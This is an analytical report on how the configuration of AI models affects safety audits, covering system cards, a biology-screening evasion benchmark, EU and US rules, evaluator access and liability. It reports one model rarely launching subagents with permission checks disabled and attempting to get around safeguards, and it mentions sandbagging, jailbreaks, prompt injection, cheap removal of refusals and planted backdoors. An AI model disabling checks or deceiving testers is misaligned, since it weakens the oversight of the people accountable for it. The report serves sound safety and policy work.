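| Judge | Name and version of the judge model, and its agreement with humans on a sample |
| Worst configuration found | Role-play prompt, email tool, helpful-only copy, temperature 1, high reasoning, filters off: 42 failures in 2,000 fresh runs, or 2.1 percent (1.3 to 3.2 percent after correcting for ten retests) |
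| Changes that require a retest | New weights or further training; new tools or permissions; a new scaffold; changed filters, default settings or standard system prompts |

The configurations an audit excludes are as important as its results, because a customer whose product uses one of them can't rely on the audit. The auditor should describe the worst configuration fully so that others can reproduce it, but may have to give some details only to the developer.

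A retest doesn't have to repeat the whole audit. Bhardwaj estimates that about 100 runs of a task are enough to detect a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing the drop. *AgentAssay* also uses sequential tests, whose preset stopping rules let the tester stop early without raising the error rates. In its experiments, these tests cut the number of runs by 78 percent. Each test ends in a pass, a fail or "inconclusive", which means the tester needs more runs to decide.

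Testing for a 10-point drop is too coarse to catch rare harms. Detecting a rise in a harm's rate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent would take thousands of runs per configuration, so it makes sense to start a retest with the worst configurations from the last audit and every pair that includes the changed setting. If the developer adds a sixth tool set to the example audit, pairing it with each of the six system prompts takes at least six new configurations.

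## What do developers test today, and what do the rules require?

Developers publish many of their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI cover several configurations of each model, because testing what a model can do requires a different setup from testing what customers will see. European law now requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them. In the United States, the binding rules come from the states, while federal rules are voluntary or still in draft.

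### What the system cards cover

Anthropic released two models in September 2026 that differ only in their safeguards: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. Anthropic states which model it used for each test. It used Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to measure what the public gets. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

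In the card's introduction, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards, but when explaining its tests, it says Mythos 5.1 has none. A vetted customer therefore can't be sure that a result for "Mythos 5.1" applies to the version they can use.

The table gives examples from Anthropic's cards for three models and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Test | Configuration |
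|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Harmful requests | API without a system prompt, and the Claude.ai app with its own |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Planning and running an influence campaign | Helpful-only copy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Malicious requests to agents that write code or operate a computer | Tools on, production safeguards off |
| GPT-6 Astra | Difficult chats and jailbreaks | Safeguards around the model off |
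| GPT-6 Astra | Chats with users under 18 | Protections for minors on |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unsafe requests to agents | Some chats with plugins connected |

None of these tests used a copy that a customer had fine-tuned, but configuration matters even for ordinary customers. In the first row, Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the app, whose system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. A business that builds on the API and writes no such instructions should expect the model to handle harmful requests less well than it does in the app.

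Testing with the filters off shows how much the model itself does to prevent harm. Of the models Anthropic compared as agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. Production filters may stop some of those requests, but this test doesn't measure how many. The helpful-only copy of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and the people being manipulated were simulated.

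OpenAI reports one set of jailbreak results by the number of attempts the attacker gets. The model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt, so these results reflect what a persistent user would experience. Averages are harder to interpret. In OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the time, up from 96.23 percent for the earlier model. If each attack independently had the remaining 0.21 percent chance of success, an agent that faced 330 attacks would have an even chance of obeying at least one.

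The same weights can also behave differently for different users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. An auditor with an unflagged account will therefore see a more permissive model than flagged users do, but if the tests get the account flagged, the auditor may see a less permissive model than the public does.

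Even the developer can misconfigure a test. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because of a misconfiguration in the original tests. It had already added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A week after the correction, it added an appendix on Dots, its personal agents.

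Models can also create configurations that nobody chose. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model very rarely launched subagents (agents that handle part of a task) with their permission checks disabled. These cases and other attempts to get around safeguards made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. An audit that lists only the settings people can select would miss such configurations.

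For open-weight models, testing different versions of the weights, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, is more useful than testing with filters on. But the results are hard to compare across companies. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered out and how much computing power the filtering took.

### A fault that the filters hid

A test of GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026 shows what an auditor can miss by testing only the finished product. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes variants of the model that share a checkpoint but have different safeguards. One benchmark tested whether an agent would help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

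| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| All production safeguards on | 100% |
| Biology filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology filters off, updated version | 100% |
| No biology safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this benchmark even with the filters off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused. Testing the production setup could not have revealed this, because the filters there blocked everything. The model's own refusals matter because a jailbreak might get past the filters, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers.

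SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and OpenAI supplied new versions on November 6, eleven days before the public release. The improvement from 2.1 to 100 percent is encouraging, but SecureBio measured it on the same benchmark that had revealed the fault. Testing with new requests would better show whether the model had learned to refuse this kind of help in general.

The variant without any biology safeguards, tested to measure ability, scored 69.8 percent on the benchmark, compared with 72.8 percent for the equivalent variant of GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who got past both layers of protection would therefore have gained little from the newer model on this task.

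Late fixes also make earlier test results outdated. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted when both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after noticing that they had become easier to jailbreak. The fix was sensible, but a refusal rate measured before it applies to a configuration that customers never received.

### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act lets the European Commission enforce the duties from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent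 of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Anthropic has written a single compliance framework for both the Code and California's law on frontier models.

The Code's safety and security chapter asks for state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers should try to avoid underestimating a model and to prevent it from deceiving them, for instance by sandbagging. Suggested methods include better prompts, tools and scaffolds, more computing power per answer, and fine-tuning. The effort should at least match what realistic misusers could do. The tests should also match the model's expected use, including the tools and scaffolds it will have. A developer has to consider the products it plans to build with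 the model. It also has to consider products built on similar models if it knows of them and can't rule out that its own model will be used the same way.

These requirements would rule out an audit that used only plain chat questions to test a model sold for agents. Meeting them can be difficult even for a careful developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on hard scientific tasks. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But the teams also had significant practical problems with the product and its tools that were not necessarily due to the model's abilities, so the same weights might have done more with better software.

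The Code also asks developers to update their risk reports after material changes, including further training, new tools, more computing power per answer or new uses. That list covers many of the changes that should prompt a retest. The Code's weak point is the word "expected", because a developer can plan for customer-service bots and coding agents and still overlook the consistency sentence in Rodríguez Salgado's experiment, which would have looked harmless in either.

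### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models explain when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure can use a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. If the original model had no systemic risk, the new provider's duties, such as documenting training data, apply only to the change.

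Removing refusals takes far less computation than that. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The threshold for a model with systemic risk is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about 550,000 times higher. A person who uploads an unrestricted copy can therefore stay well below the threshold, although other laws, such as those against helping with cybercrime, may still apply.

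The rule reasonably protects small businesses, since a shop that tunes a model to write in its house style should not have to run a developer's safety program. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety, because a $50 training job can remove nearly all of a model's refusals. A better rule would keep the computing threshold for ordinary tuning and add a narrow duty for anyone who publishes a copy whose safeguards were deliberately removed.

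### American law, promises and drafts

Bengio and colleagues observed in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law lets developers decide which configurations to test. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

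At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. These commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

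Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | How it might reach a changed configuration |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Provider duties for modifiers above the computing threshold |
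| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Tests should match expected tools and uses |
| California's act | Law | New report after a substantial change by the developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Through the outside auditors, if they test more than the standard product |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Through federal evaluations, but without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Through approval before an advanced model's release |
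| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Through liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

Approval before release can't cover the system prompts, tools and training that customers add later. A regulator could compensate by requiring developers to test a modified copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Liability applies after a model has done harm, so it doesn't depend on anyone having tested the right configuration. But a rule about unintended actions may not make the original developer liable for a copy that an attacker has trained to write malware, because that copy does what the attacker intended. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures also wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

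### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators who test a model shortly before release usually depend on the version and access its developer provides. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 through an API, with some information from Anthropic, and recorded its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. METR was not paid. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final version.

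METR has since gained deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

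Evaluators sometimes get models without safeguards. Anthropic gives outside testers a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. OpenAI gave SecureBio the variant without biology safeguards. The EU Code asks signatories to offer independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

Evaluators who work on site at the company or have API access to a helpful-only model may still not be allowed to fine-tune the model. In the biology experiment by Che and colleagues, an evaluator restricted to prompts would have missed most of the model's hidden knowledge, even if the model had complied with every request.

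Redactions can be reasonable, since a full description of a successful jailbreak would help people copy it. But they can remove the system prompt, tools or filter settings that customers need to judge whether a result applies to them. A workable compromise is to publish the type of configuration and the failure rate, but give the exact prompt only to the developer and the regulator.

### Who should answer for an untested configuration?

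When a model causes harm in a configuration its developer never tested, the developer, the business that deployed it and the person who modified it can each blame the others. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

The best argument for holding the developer responsible is that it knows the most about the model and can prevent the most harm. It has the training data, the weights and the helpful-only copy, and one round of its tests can protect thousands of customers. It can also foresee many of the changes others will make. Anyone who publishes a capable model's weights in 2026 knows that other people will make copies that don't refuse requests, possibly within days. The developer's best reply is that it can't test every prompt and tool set. If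 it had to pay for every harm in every configuration, it might stop publishing weights or offering an API, and honest users would lose access too.

A deploying business chooses the instructions, the tools and the users, and it often understands the subject better than the developer. The county office from the voting example is the only party that knows its helpline uses an old voter guide. The office could ask the helpline 300 questions drawn at random from those callers ask. If every answer were right, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the error rate was at most 1 percent. But a business can't inspect the weights, and it may not learn that the developer has changed a filter. It would be harsh to blame a business for adding an ordinary sentence about consistency if the developer knew such sentences could lead to harm and hadn't warned anyone.

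The case against the modifier is strongest when the change was deliberate. The person who removed the refusals and advertised the result for cyberattacks created that particular copy. A modifier can also plant a backdoor that neither the developer nor the deploying business could realistically find. But uploaders may be anonymous, in another country or unable to pay for the damage. People who fine-tune a model on harmless data can also weaken its safeguards without knowing it. They have been careless only if someone told them to retest and they didn't.

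Responsibility should therefore depend on who could have discovered the danger with reasonable effort. The developer should be responsible for failures in ordinary use and, if it publishes the weights, for what the model can do once someone removes its refusals. A business that deploys the model should be responsible for the documents, tools and permissions it adds, and anyone who modifies the model should be responsible for deliberate changes and for ignoring a clear warning. This division works only if developers publish which configurations they tested. A business that can't find out whether its setup was tested can't know that it needs to run its own tests, so the developer should then bear more of the blame.
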